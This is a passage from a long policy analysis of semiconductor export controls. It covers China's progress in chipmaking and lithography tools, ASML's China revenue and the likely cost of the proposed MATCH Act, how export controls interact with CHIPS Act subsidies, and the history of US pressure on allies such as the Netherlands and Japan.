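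Recruiting is the third part of the policy. Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, now leads a Chinese team working on EUV light sources. The team's light source converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% that a commercial machine needs. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), recruits to the Shenzhen project received signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (very roughly $400,000 to $700,000), and some worked under false names. One source told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML staff. European privacy law limits how closely ASML can track former employees, and a Dutch court order has little force in Shenzhen.

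### Did export controls speed this up?

Much of the effort began before the American controls of October 2022. Beijing had funded scanner projects in 2002 and 2008, the Big Fund had raised two rounds of money, and Huawei's toolmaking network was taking shape by 2021. Reuters described the EUV project as the result of a six-year programme, which would mean it began around 2019 or 2020.

That does not rule out an effect from the controls, because some began before October 2022. The Dutch had withheld EUV scanners since 2019, and Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020, after which Huawei began to support Chinese toolmakers. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 therefore misses part of the effect.

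The clearest change after 2022 was in who bought Chinese chipmaking machines. YMTC lost access to American tools that year and CXMT in January 2025, and both turned to the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura. American Affairs makes the fullest case that this helped the toolmakers improve. It argues that fabs had previously used Chinese suppliers to bargain with foreign ones. Once the fabs depended on Chinese tools, engineers from both sides worked together on production lines, and the toolmakers learned faster than they could in a laboratory. American Affairs projects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could get half its tools from Chinese suppliers, even without government support.

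The timing supports this account. Hwatsing's jump in polishing came in 2023, and Piotech made nearly all its gains between 2022 and 2024. CSET concludes that the controls "almost certainly" contributed to demand for Chinese machines, but its market-share data are not enough to separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies.

Equipment that the controls mostly don't cover provides a rough comparison with fabrication tools, which they target. Between 2019 and 2024, China's share of the world market for the simplest chip-testing machines rose by 24 percentage points to 69%, a bigger gain than in any kind of fabrication tool. Chinese companies can evidently gain market share without export controls when the technology is simple enough. In 2025, however, China gained share in fabrication tools and lost share in every major category of testing and packaging equipment. One year of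 data doesn't prove much, but this is what one would expect if the controls were steering Chinese buyers towards local suppliers.

However, by Allen's count, the leading Chinese toolmakers did not increase their research spending any faster after 2021. Overall, the evidence suggests that the controls brought Chinese firms customers sooner but did less to increase their research. The earlier customers mattered most in etching, deposition and cleaning, where these firms already had machines that nearly worked.

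In lithography, by contrast, the ban on selling EUV scanners to China has not yet led to a Chinese production machine. Until 2023, Chinese fabs could buy almost any immersion scanner from ASML, so they had no reason to test a Chinese one. SMIC's trial of the Yuliangsheng machine became public a year after the Dutch extended their controls to older models. The controls probably helped persuade SMIC to test it, but having a willing customer does not greatly shorten the work on lasers and lenses.

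### What forecasters expect

| Forecaster and date | Immersion DUV | EUV | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML, 2024 | | China 10 to 15 years behind | An executive's judgement |
| Reuters' sources, December 2025 | | Working chips from the prototype by about 2030 | Knowledge of the project |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 | An analyst's judgement |
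| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm production between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale 5 nm production between 2037 and 2044 | ASML's history |
| UBS, September 2026 | Volume production of scanners in two to five years | About ten years away | Partly Chinese patent filings |
| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University, April 2026 | | Volume production unlikely within a decade | Difficulty of optics, masks and resist |

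These forecasts are partly compatible because they refer to different milestones. Reuters' sources mean a first working chip, Patel means a machine that is not yet ready for sale, and the AI Futures Project means large-scale commercial production. From 2006 to 2019, ASML had machines at the stage Patel describes. The prototype could therefore make chips in 2030 and still be many years from competing with ASML.

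UBS, as reported by CNews, puts China's lithography at the level ASML reached in 2004. Its DUV estimate covers scanners of any quality, so 7 nm could come later. Ahn, an EUV specialist, told The Korea Herald in *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that a one-off demonstration was possible. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, he suggests that Chinese announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Fouquet has a reason to predict a long delay, since that would reassure ASML's investors.

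The AI Futures Project, which explains its method most fully, matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 scanner to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to ship the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC took three more to use immersion scanners for 7 nm production. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. Counting instead from the start of each industry's development gives 2032 to 2038. Both methods depend on a single company's history, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

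The forecast came out a month before the news about Aishengna. If Aishengna's 2026 scanner matches the NXT:1950i of 2009, the first method gives 2032 to 2035, only a year earlier. Chinese fabs could beat those dates by accepting low yields, as SMIC has done with ASML's machines. For EUV, the most optimistic account in American Affairs is that Huawei's network will make small numbers of chips below 5 nm in 2027, but that depends on unconfirmed reports that SiCarrier received a prototype in early 2025.

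The wait for other machines is much shorter. Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to take 52% of the home market for wafer-making tools in 2028, up from 28% in 2026, and they could do so while selling almost no scanners. The best early sign of progress in lithography would be production wafers from an Aishengna machine at SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT, along with figures for the machine's speed and yield. Delivering close to 20 scanners in 2027 would show that Aishengna had solved its parts problem.

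## Do subsidies and export controls strengthen or weaken each other?

Export controls and the CHIPS Act both aim to keep China well behind in advanced chips, and they affect the same toolmakers. The controls take Chinese orders away from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, while subsidised American fabs give them new orders. The two policies strengthen each other if the new fabs replace the lost Chinese customers, but weaken each other if the controls shrink the toolmakers' research budgets or push Chinese money into the older chips that some subsidised American fabs make.

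So far the AI boom has mattered more than either effect. ASML expects its sales outside China to grow in 2026 by more than twice what it would probably lose from a wide ban, and little of the growth has come from American fabs.

### What the toolmakers sell in China

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the five companies' sales to China rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to $38 billion in 2024. Tokyo Electron earned 44% of its 2024 revenue from China. More recently, Lam earned 34%, KLA about a third and Applied Materials 30%.

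China accounted for 33% of ASML's machine sales in 2025, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. Its share of ASML's total sales, which include servicing and upgrades, was 29.1%. ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report, gives machine sales of €24.5 billion and total sales of €32.7 billion, so China bought about €8.1 billion of machines and €9.5 billion in total. IO+ applies the 33% to total revenue, which overstates ASML's sales to China by more than €1 billion.

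| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales | China's share of all ASML's sales | All sales to China | ASML's research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | | | |
| 2023 | 29% | | | |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion | €4.3 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% | €9.5 billion | €4.7 billion |
| First half of 2026 | | 15.9% | €2.9 billion | €2.5 billion (other accounting rules) |

The 2023 figure comes from Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026). The article gives it as a share of total revenue, but it is probably a share of machine sales.

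ASML's research spending rose by 9% in 2025 while its sales to China fell by about 7%. In the first half of 2026, sales to China were 22% lower than a year earlier, and ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) shows research costs 40% higher. Most of that increase is due to accounting, because European rules let a company record some development spending as an asset instead of a cost. ASML recorded €575 million this way in the first half of 2025 but only €92 million a year later. With these amounts included, research spending rose by about 10%, partly because of the cost of a reorganisation.

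ASML's research spending has therefore not fallen. Schumacher's CSIS study of 30 chip and equipment companies similarly found that research spending grew faster at those affected by the October 2022 controls. Neither result shows what the companies would have spent with more Chinese revenue.

### What the MATCH Act would cost ASML

Servicing and upgrades in China brought ASML about €1.4 billion in 2025, the difference between its total sales to China and its machine sales there. That was only about 4% of its revenue, so a servicing ban alone cannot cause the 14% to 15% loss of revenue that IO+ attributed to a full ban on servicing, citing ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen.

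AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML* attributes the same percentages to Bank of America and describes them as the effect of banning both immersion scanners and servicing, before any replacement sales. A rough check supports this version. ASML sold €10.3 billion of immersion scanners in 2025, according to ASML (2025). If China bought a third of them, the same share as for all machines, its purchases came to €3.4 billion. Adding the €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades gives about €4.9 billion, or 15% of revenue.

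The loss is thus closer to €5 billion a year. Applying the percentage to ASML's larger 2026 revenue gives €6 billion or more, but that is too high because China's share has shrunk since 2025. JPMorgan's analysts expect a smaller effect, with 2028 revenue about 10% below their earlier forecasts, according to *1/3 unter dem Rekord* (2026), a German investors' article.

Dassen's own comments on replacement sales are vaguer. Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range* reports that he said other regions could partly make up for lost Chinese sales and that the extra demand for DUV machines is coming from outside China.

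### Who is buying instead

ASML assigns each sale to the country where the customer's fab is, so a scanner for TSMC's Arizona site counts as an American sale. Its regional figures are therefore a fair measure of how much demand the subsidies have created.

| ASML's sales, € billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.71 | 2.88 | −0.83 |
| South Korea | 4.41 | 7.09 | +2.67 |
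| Taiwan | 4.36 | 5.11 | +0.75 |
| United States | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Everywhere else | 1.00 | 1.07 | +0.07 |
| Total | 15.43 | 18.09 | +2.66 |

South Korea's increase was more than three times China's fall. ASML's machine sales to memory makers rose by 53% over the same period, which suggests that the AI industry's demand for memory was the main cause. Sales to the United States did not grow, although the CHIPS Act was in its fourth year. They came to €4.1 billion for the whole of 2025, according to ASML's *Tax Report 2025*, less than half of sales to China.

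American orders may still come. A fab buys most of its scanners after the building is up, and several of the largest subsidised fabs, such as Intel's in Ohio, have not reached that stage. Companies that hurried to start construction before the tax credit's deadline will also need machines over the following years.

Demand from the AI boom has been much larger. In January 2026 ASML forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year. The Vanguard USA reports that by October the forecast was €44 billion to €45 billion, which already reaches the bottom of the range ASML had given for 2030. The midpoint rose by €8 billion, nearly as much as a year of sales to China. ASML took €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML reports €32.7bn sales, €9.6bn net income for 2025*. If China provides 20% of 2026 sales, as ASML expects, sales to everyone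 else will grow by about €12 billion in a year.

ASML is also short of capacity. It plans to raise output of immersion scanners by 30% in 2027, from about 130 a year to about 170, and is looking into a further 30% for 2028. If China buys a third of current output, the 2027 increase roughly equals China's purchases. When demand exceeds supply, a supplier loses little from a ban on sales to one customer, because another customer buys the machine. If that customer is an allied fab, the control adds to allied capacity as well as holding back China's.

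The shortage will not last for ever. In the last slowdown, Chinese customers kept ASML's factories busy while others were cautious. China's share of the company's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as ASML worked through a backlog of Chinese orders. A ban would leave it without those customers in the next slowdown.

### What happened to American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

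The most careful study of the cost to suppliers is *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It uses hand-collected dates on which the US government added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, and matches the names to a database of which companies supply which. It compares American companies whose Chinese customers were listed with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

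The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Spending on plant and equipment did not fall significantly, and the main results do not cover research. Banks also made fewer term loans to these companies, charged them more and gave them less time to repay.

In the 20 days after a listing, suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than the market's movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. The $130 billion is a one-off fall in what investors think the companies are worth, so it cannot be compared directly with a yearly loss of sales or a year of subsidy.

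The most important result for the CHIPS Act is that suppliers gained no significant number of new buyers in the United States or allied countries in the three years after a listing. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that export controls may need support from policies that raise domestic demand for the same products, and cite the CHIPS Act as consistent with that aim. Their data stop in 2022 or 2023, before subsidised fabs could place many orders, so they cannot show whether the Act has raised that demand.

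The listed Chinese companies coped better than their American suppliers. They replaced those suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number overall. Existing suppliers from other countries also earned more after a listing, especially those from countries allied with the United States. ASML is an example in the study. This is independent evidence for the MATCH Act sponsors' complaint about backfilling, though ASML has no American competitor in scanners.

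A product-level study by Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues reached a different result. They matched the products under American export controls to detailed customs codes and compared how American exports to China and to other countries changed from 2017 to 2021. They found no evidence of the effect they had expected. Both results can be true if some companies lost listed customers while others sold more to unlisted ones, as Lam did in 2023 and 2024. Both studies also cover many industries. Few of the suppliers in the New York sample make chipmaking machines, and fewer still had customers waiting for their products.

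### A year of lost sales against a year of subsidy

Suppose that the MATCH Act cost each of the five toolmakers about half of its Chinese sales, the fraction Bank of America's estimate implies for ASML. Suppose also that the CHIPS Act's manufacturing fund pays out evenly over five years and that machines make up 70% of a fab's cost.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five toolmakers' sales to China, 2024 | $38 billion |
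| Loss if a ban removes half | $19 billion a year |
| Manufacturing fund of $39 billion over five years | $7.8 billion a year |
| Machines that this money buys directly, at 70% | $5.5 billion a year |
| Fab spending needed to replace the lost sales ($19 billion ÷ 0.7) | $27 billion a year |
| Fab spending needed per dollar from the fund | about $3.50 |

The grants alone would replace less than a third of the loss. To replace all of it, each dollar of grant would have to lead to $3.50 of fab spending that would not otherwise have happened. That looks easy at first, since TSMC's award was only about a tenth of its planned investment in Arizona. The 35% tax credit on $27 billion of extra fab spending would add $9.5 billion to the bill. Washington would then pay about $17 billion a year in grants and credits to replace $19 billion of sales, although the US would also get the fabs.

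It is harder to tell how much of the spending is new. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, classes the Act's effect on TSMC's Arizona project as one of "scale and schedule, not existence", so part of the $65 billion would have been spent without the grant. Toolmakers gain even less than that suggests, because TSMC would have bought the same machines to build the same capacity in Taiwan.

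Dassen said in 2024 that ASML's sales depend on worldwide demand for wafers, wherever the fabs are. This leads to a similar conclusion about the controls. If he was right, companies outside China will build the fabs that China cannot equip, and the toolmakers will recover most of the $19 billion. But a subsidised fab in Arizona will then add little to their sales, because it replaces one elsewhere. Anyone who plays down the cost of the controls for this reason therefore cannot also count the subsidies as compensation. If Dassen was wrong, the toolmakers lose more from the controls and gain more from the subsidies.

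The CHIPS Act's research fund would not make up, in size or subject, for the research that the five companies might cut if they lost $19 billion of sales. ASML spends 14.4% of its revenue on research. If all five companies cut research by that share of the lost sales, the cut would be about $2.7 billion a year. The fund, spread over five years, is worth about $2 billion a year, and quantum computing accounts for most of what Commerce committed from May to October 2026. The $2.7 billion is close to a worst case, though, since research spending has kept rising while sales to China have fallen.

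### Does building more widen the gap faster than denying China machines?

Whether subsidies and export controls strengthen or weaken each other depends on how one measures the gap between the US and China. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce computing power equal to 23 million H100 chips, and Huawei 880,000.

Nvidia produces about 26 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. Halving Huawei's output would double that ratio by removing 440,000 H100 equivalents, while doubling Nvidia's output to get the same result would require another 23 million. Cutting Huawei's output therefore raises the ratio with a far smaller change in production. Expanding Nvidia's output is the much easier way to widen the absolute gap, because a 4% increase would add more than Huawei makes in total.

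The military argument for controls is mostly about the absolute amount of computing power China has, which allied fabs cannot reduce. The argument about leadership in AI depends more on the ratio or difference between allied and Chinese computing power, and there the boom in allied production matters at least as much as the controls.

The CHIPS Act has added little to chip output so far. TSMC planned 50,000 wafers a month for its first two Arizona fabs. That is a small share of TSMC's total but more than Nikkei's figure for China's current 7 nm output, and each Arizona wafer carries denser chips. But if most of that capacity would otherwise have been built in Taiwan, the Act moves advanced production without adding much to it. *GPS-Bench* similarly concludes that Washington's stake in Intel changed who holds the company's shares but not how fast it builds.

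If a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's fabs, the allied lead in advanced chips would shrink at once, and what was left would depend heavily on fabs in Arizona, Texas and South Korea. China's 7 nm capacity, somewhere between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month, would then be close to TSMC's planned output in Arizona, though the Chinese chips would be worse. In this respect subsidies and export controls hardly compete, because controls keep China's output low and subsidies determine how much of the lead would survive the loss of Taiwan.

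### Chinese machines in subsidised fabs

The CHIPS Act's guardrails limit what a funding recipient builds in China and what research it does with Chinese companies. They don't stop a recipient from buying a Chinese etching machine for a fab in Ohio, though the research rule could prevent it from developing a new etching process with the machine's maker. The Chip EQUIP Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2024, proposed to stop recipients from buying Chinese chipmaking machines for CHIPS-funded projects.

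Such a rule would cost American fabs little at the moment, because Chinese toolmakers sell mostly in China. It would matter more after a wide ban on tool exports to China, which would leave AMEC and Naura with most of the Chinese market for etching and deposition machines. Without a purchasing rule, they could use the income and experience from that market to sell cheaply to subsidized American fabs. Lam and Applied Materials, having lost sales in China because of the export ban, would then lose sales in the United States as well.

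The controls already push subsidised companies towards Chinese suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix are testing Chinese machines for their fabs in China, and much of what their engineers learn would be useful at the sites in Texas and Indiana for which the companies hold CHIPS awards.

A purchasing rule would also have to define what counts as a Chinese company. ACM Research, for example, is listed in the United States but operates mainly in Shanghai. If the rule used the guardrails' definition of an entity of concern, a toolmaker could arrange its headquarters and shareholdings to avoid meeting that definition.

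### Subsidy against subsidy in older chips

Other governments have responded to the CHIPS Act with their own funding. *GPS-Bench* lists the third phase of China's Big Fund and Japan's $3.9 billion for the chipmaker Rapidus among these responses. The European Union's own Chips Act aims to raise more than €43 billion, according to *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026). When many governments subsidise chipmakers, the subsidies partly offset each other, because each government is partly paying companies to turn down the others' offers.

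Export controls are most likely to undermine the subsidies in older chips. Until 2024, Chinese fabs could still buy most of the scanners they needed for 28 nm and above, and Chinese capacity for these chips has grown far faster than world demand. Some CHIPS money goes to American fabs that would have to compete with this capacity. Controlling only advanced chips can add to that capacity by making older chips the easiest place for Beijing to spend.

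This year's trade figures don't show a glut of Chinese chips. China's chip exports were worth $256.75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, 104% more than a year earlier, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. But the average value of each chip rose by 96%, so the number of chips grew by only about 4%. Higher memory prices probably explain much of the rise, though they can also hide falling prices for simpler chips.

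A ban on all immersion scanners would slow the growth of Chinese 28 nm capacity and so protect the American fabs that compete with it. This is the best example of the MATCH Act supporting the CHIPS Act. But toolmakers would lose sales, and carmakers might pay more for chips.

### When the policies help each other and when they clash

In economic models, subsidies and export controls can either strengthen or weaken each other. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman that models technology transfer between countries. In that model, comprehensive restrictions on chips could leave the United States better off, even though individual suppliers lose. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism* models subsidies and trade barriers together, with two countries and one company in each. The companies invest in research, and their products become more valuable as more people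 use them. The combined policies raise or lower welfare depending on the circumstances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones let evasion continue. The best results come when the controlled companies can bear the cost of complying.

Subsidies can help companies bear the cost of export controls, and the case for combining the two policies is strongest for machines China cannot yet make. A ban on selling scanners to China brings Chinese suppliers few sales for several years, and ASML can send the machines to allied fabs as long as it has a backlog of orders. The policies are more likely to clash for etching and deposition machines, because the Chinese suppliers AMEC and Naura can quickly take over the lost sales. Subsidies for American fabs would then have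 to support Lam and Applied Materials against rivals the controls had strengthened.

Controls also work against subsidies when they restrict a company that is supposed to build an American fab. For example, if the United States strictly limited SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, it could lose a $45 billion project in New York by SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm, which is far more investment than SK Hynix's CHIPS award brings in. Longer licences for such plants would ease the conflict but would also allow better memory production in China.

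Subsidies may only temporarily help toolmakers replace lost Chinese sales. If Congress passes the MATCH Act this month, toolmakers would lose Chinese orders in 2027 and 2028, when fabs that broke ground in time for the tax credit should still be buying machines. But the House texts would keep the ban in force for five years, so it could outlast the subsidised demand unless Congress renews the credit.

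## Does American pressure bring allies into line?

The MATCH Act's sponsors expect the Netherlands and Japan to copy American controls once they face a deadline. The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, thinks coercion makes cooperation harder. After talks in Washington in June 2026, he said export controls work best when countries join out of conviction, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Four earlier disputes give some evidence for each view.

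| Dispute | What Washington wanted | How it pressed | What it got | How long that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet gas pipeline, 1982 | No Western equipment or cheap credit for the pipeline | American law applied to companies in Europe | A looser joint policy on Soviet trade, which France disowned | The ban on foreign companies ended within five months |
| EUV licence, 2019 | No EUV scanner in China | An intelligence assessment and an appeal to the Dutch prime minister | The Dutch let the licence lapse | About seven years so far |
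| Understanding of January 2023 | Dutch and Japanese versions of the American controls | Private talks, after Washington had restricted its own toolmakers | National control lists, narrower than the American one | More than three years so far |
| Two older ASML scanners, 2023–24 | None for advanced Chinese fabs | An American licence requirement that would end when the Dutch adopted their own | A Dutch licence requirement for buyers anywhere outside the EU | Two years so far |

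### The Soviet gas pipeline

In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law with Soviet encouragement, and President Reagan banned American sales of some oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies were then supplying a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. At the Versailles summit in early June 1982, Reagan asked the allies to limit credit to Moscow and tighten export controls through CoCom, the Western body that coordinated them, but they agreed to little. Twelve days later, as Bruegel recounts, he extended the ban to American-controlled companies abroad and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

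The order also divided Washington, where a former US official recalls a "huge and bloody" debate inside the administration in an ADST oral history. European governments had a lot at stake, because Soviet orders for pipeline equipment could reach $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the decade. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted the view that these orders could make the difference between prosperity and recession for some industries.

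France ordered a French company in July to deliver its equipment anyway, according to Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline*. In the Netherlands, a subsidiary of an American company refused to deliver 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, because they were bound for the Soviet Union. Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V* describes the resulting lawsuit, in which the court in The Hague ordered the subsidiary to deliver.

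The 1982 rule claimed authority over foreign goods derived from American technical data, much as the foreign direct product rule does now. The European Communities replied in their *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". They added that Washington had acted under its foreign policy powers, not its national security powers, so it could not claim to be protecting itself.

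Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November (Reagan Library, 1982). In return, the allies agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods and to work towards common rules on export credit. When reporters asked whether he had caved in, Reagan answered that the sanctions had "served their purpose". France dissociated itself from the agreement within days, according to The Press' *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982), and the pipeline went ahead.

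Reagan's claim is partly fair. The allies refused a common policy in 1981 and again at Versailles, then accepted one after five months of sanctions. But Secretary of State George Shultz told the National Security Council that the allies had carefully avoided discussing the sanctions during the talks, which let them feel they were not negotiating "under duress", according to minutes held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The sanctions may have made an agreement urgent, but the negotiators reached one by keeping the sanctions out of the talks.

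*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that American attempts to police allies' exports caused political crises even under CoCom, when conditions strongly favoured cooperation. CoCom survived these crises, however, and outlasted the pipeline dispute by more than a decade.

ChinaTalk gives several reasons why the MATCH Act might meet less resistance than the 1982 pipeline sanctions did. Washington surprised its allies then, but it has been negotiating with them over chipmaking machines for years. European leaders saw the pipeline as a way to depend less on oil from the Middle East, while the Act mainly threatens particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments also already tolerate American jurisdiction over their companies' machines when the machines ship from third countries.

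The sponsors can also invoke national security, which weakens one of the 1982 legal objections. The objection about territory remains, and the Dutch government now makes it. The more important change is that European companies now comply with American sanctions much more than they did in 1982. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) examines why. The French company could obey the French government because it already had the American technology it needed for the order, but ASML constantly needs new American parts.

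### Three agreements since 2019

In 2019 ASML was about to ship an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the licence lapsed, according to Amuse on X. IO+ describes the pressure as heavy. Complying was fairly easy for the Dutch because it required no new law or public refusal. Rutte's two successors have kept the policy.

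Washington asked for much more in its January 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. It had restricted its own toolmakers three months earlier and wanted both countries to follow. Japan's export controls took effect about six months after the understanding, and the Dutch controls just over seven months after it. Benson and Linafelter, writing for CSIS, say both governments acted discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation.

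Supporters of the MATCH Act say the allies have failed to live up to their commitments, but outsiders cannot check this because the governments never published what they agreed. Benson and Linafelter say that neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government can control goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not cover. But both did so in 2023, when they added machines to their control lists on national authority. The constraints on them are mostly political.

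The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is the US licence requirement for two older ASML scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Washington designed it to lapse once the exporting country adopted its own requirement. When the Netherlands did so in September 2024, ASML told shareholders that licensing would move from Washington to The Hague.

Amuse on X correctly cites this as proof that the president can win over allies without a new law. But the Act's sponsors can cite it too, because the United States used the method the Act would make compulsory, imposing its own rule and then withdrawing it when the ally had an equivalent. The episode covered only two models, though, and the Dutch minister agreed that they posed a security risk.

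Washington has got very little from its allies on repairs. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, years after American companies had to stop. This is the sponsors' best evidence that private talks can achieve no more.

Persuasion therefore has the better record, and its results have lasted longer. But the comparison overstates its advantage, because Washington tends to try coercion only in the harder cases, after persuasion has failed. The Dutch accepted controls on new machines when they agreed about the danger and could make the decision under their own law. They could also control repairs under their own law, but they have not shown that they think the danger justifies it.

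### The dispute over the MATCH Act

Dutch ministers began lobbying soon after the bill appeared in April 2026. In June Sjoerdsma met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the cabinet's second trip to Washington in a short period. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported Lutnick's allegation that an advanced ASML machine had reached China, which ASML denied. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has also raised the bill at meetings in Washington.

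The campaign became more public on 25 November, when the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch wanted to make sure the Act did not pass, according to Zhang. Berendsen and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, issued a joint declaration that reaffirmed the two countries' existing consultations on export controls. Reports of the declaration mention no Dutch promise to relax a control, though the bill's sponsors may see it as a sign that an ally is drifting towards Beijing.

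On 30 November EU trade ministers discussed the bill by video link with US trade representative Jamieson Greer. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and several ministers objected to it directly. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. France and Ireland supported the Netherlands. Poland's representative, Michał Baranowski, asked both sides to cooperate on China and stop threatening each other.

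According to The Straits Times, Sjoerdsma said afterwards that the administration could still choose whether to implement the Act. Greer's answer fits a tactic that ChinaTalk describes, in which officials tell foreign governments that Congress has tied their hands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that this excuse is useful in talks with China. The excuse works on the Dutch too, but it limits what an American negotiator can offer them. Amuse on X points out that the House text forbids the administration from using its waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice.

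Jetten took the dispute to Paris on 2 December. According to Global Times, President Emmanuel Macron said there, without naming the United States, that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member state comes under economic pressure.

On 3 December, the day Senator Tim Scott cleared the Act for the defence bill, the Tweede Kamer's trade committee wrote to Congress that the legislation "replaces partnership with coercion". Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML* notes that the Dutch parliament rarely addresses a foreign one directly. The next day, Jetten said the cabinet had also written to Congress.

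European officials told Politico they feared their objections would come too late, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*. The timing supports this fear. Jetten plans to raise the Act with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and according to *ASML Aktie*, Congress will probably vote around the same time. Eastland notes that the White House usually seeks final changes while negotiators merge the House and Senate defence bills, and the Act has already survived that stage.

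If Congress has voted by the time of the summit, Trump could block the Act only by vetoing the whole defence bill, which seems unlikely. Jetten would then bargain over how the administration applies the law: what counts as an equivalent Dutch rule, whether the Netherlands gets the extension, and how readily Commerce approves repairs. The 2024 handover offers a possible compromise, in which the Netherlands would adopt its own licence requirement for servicing and keep the decisions in The Hague. American officials would still have to judge the requirement strict enough.

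The United States also needs negotiators who know the chipmaking machines. Benson and Linafelter report that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost experienced negotiators and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. A deadline will produce few agreements without the American staff to negotiate them.

Japan has as much reason to worry as the Netherlands, since Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japan is also exposed to Chinese pressure. In September 2026 it protested against Chinese measures that limit Japanese exports of a chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Beijing's response to the Netherlands has so far been mild. Sjoerdsma sees no sign that Beijing will retaliate and says it treats the Act as an American matter.

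### Who depends on whom

ASML cannot finish its scanners without American parts, above all the light sources from its subsidiary Cymer. American law can reach the company through those parts and through American software. Moving Cymer's factories to Europe would not put ASML beyond that reach, because the direct product rule also covers machines made with American technology. The United States accounted for 12.5% of ASML's sales in 2025.

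American chipmakers depend on ASML at least as much. Intel, Micron and the American fabs of TSMC and Samsung need EUV scanners, which only ASML sells. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which make Nvidia's processors, need them too. When reporters asked whether the Netherlands might use this as leverage, Jetten did not say, but he ruled nothing out. "We must be prepared for everything," he said, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

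Neither Washington nor The Hague can carry out its most serious threat without hurting itself. If Washington cut ASML off from Cymer's parts, Intel would stop receiving scanners too. If The Hague withheld scanners from American fabs, Washington could withhold the parts, and customers everywhere would start to doubt Dutch supplies. Withholding scanners would also contradict the Dutch argument that export controls should target only particular security risks.

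Washington has the advantage when the threats are smaller. A ban on Chinese business might cost ASML up to 15% of its revenue, while defying American law could endanger all of it. ASML would therefore almost certainly obey the Act, whatever the Dutch government thought of it. American fabs would lose nothing at first from the ban, and they might get their machines sooner because ASML's are in short supply. The Netherlands can make the policy politically damaging for Washington, but it probably cannot persuade ASML to ignore it.

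### What the EU could do

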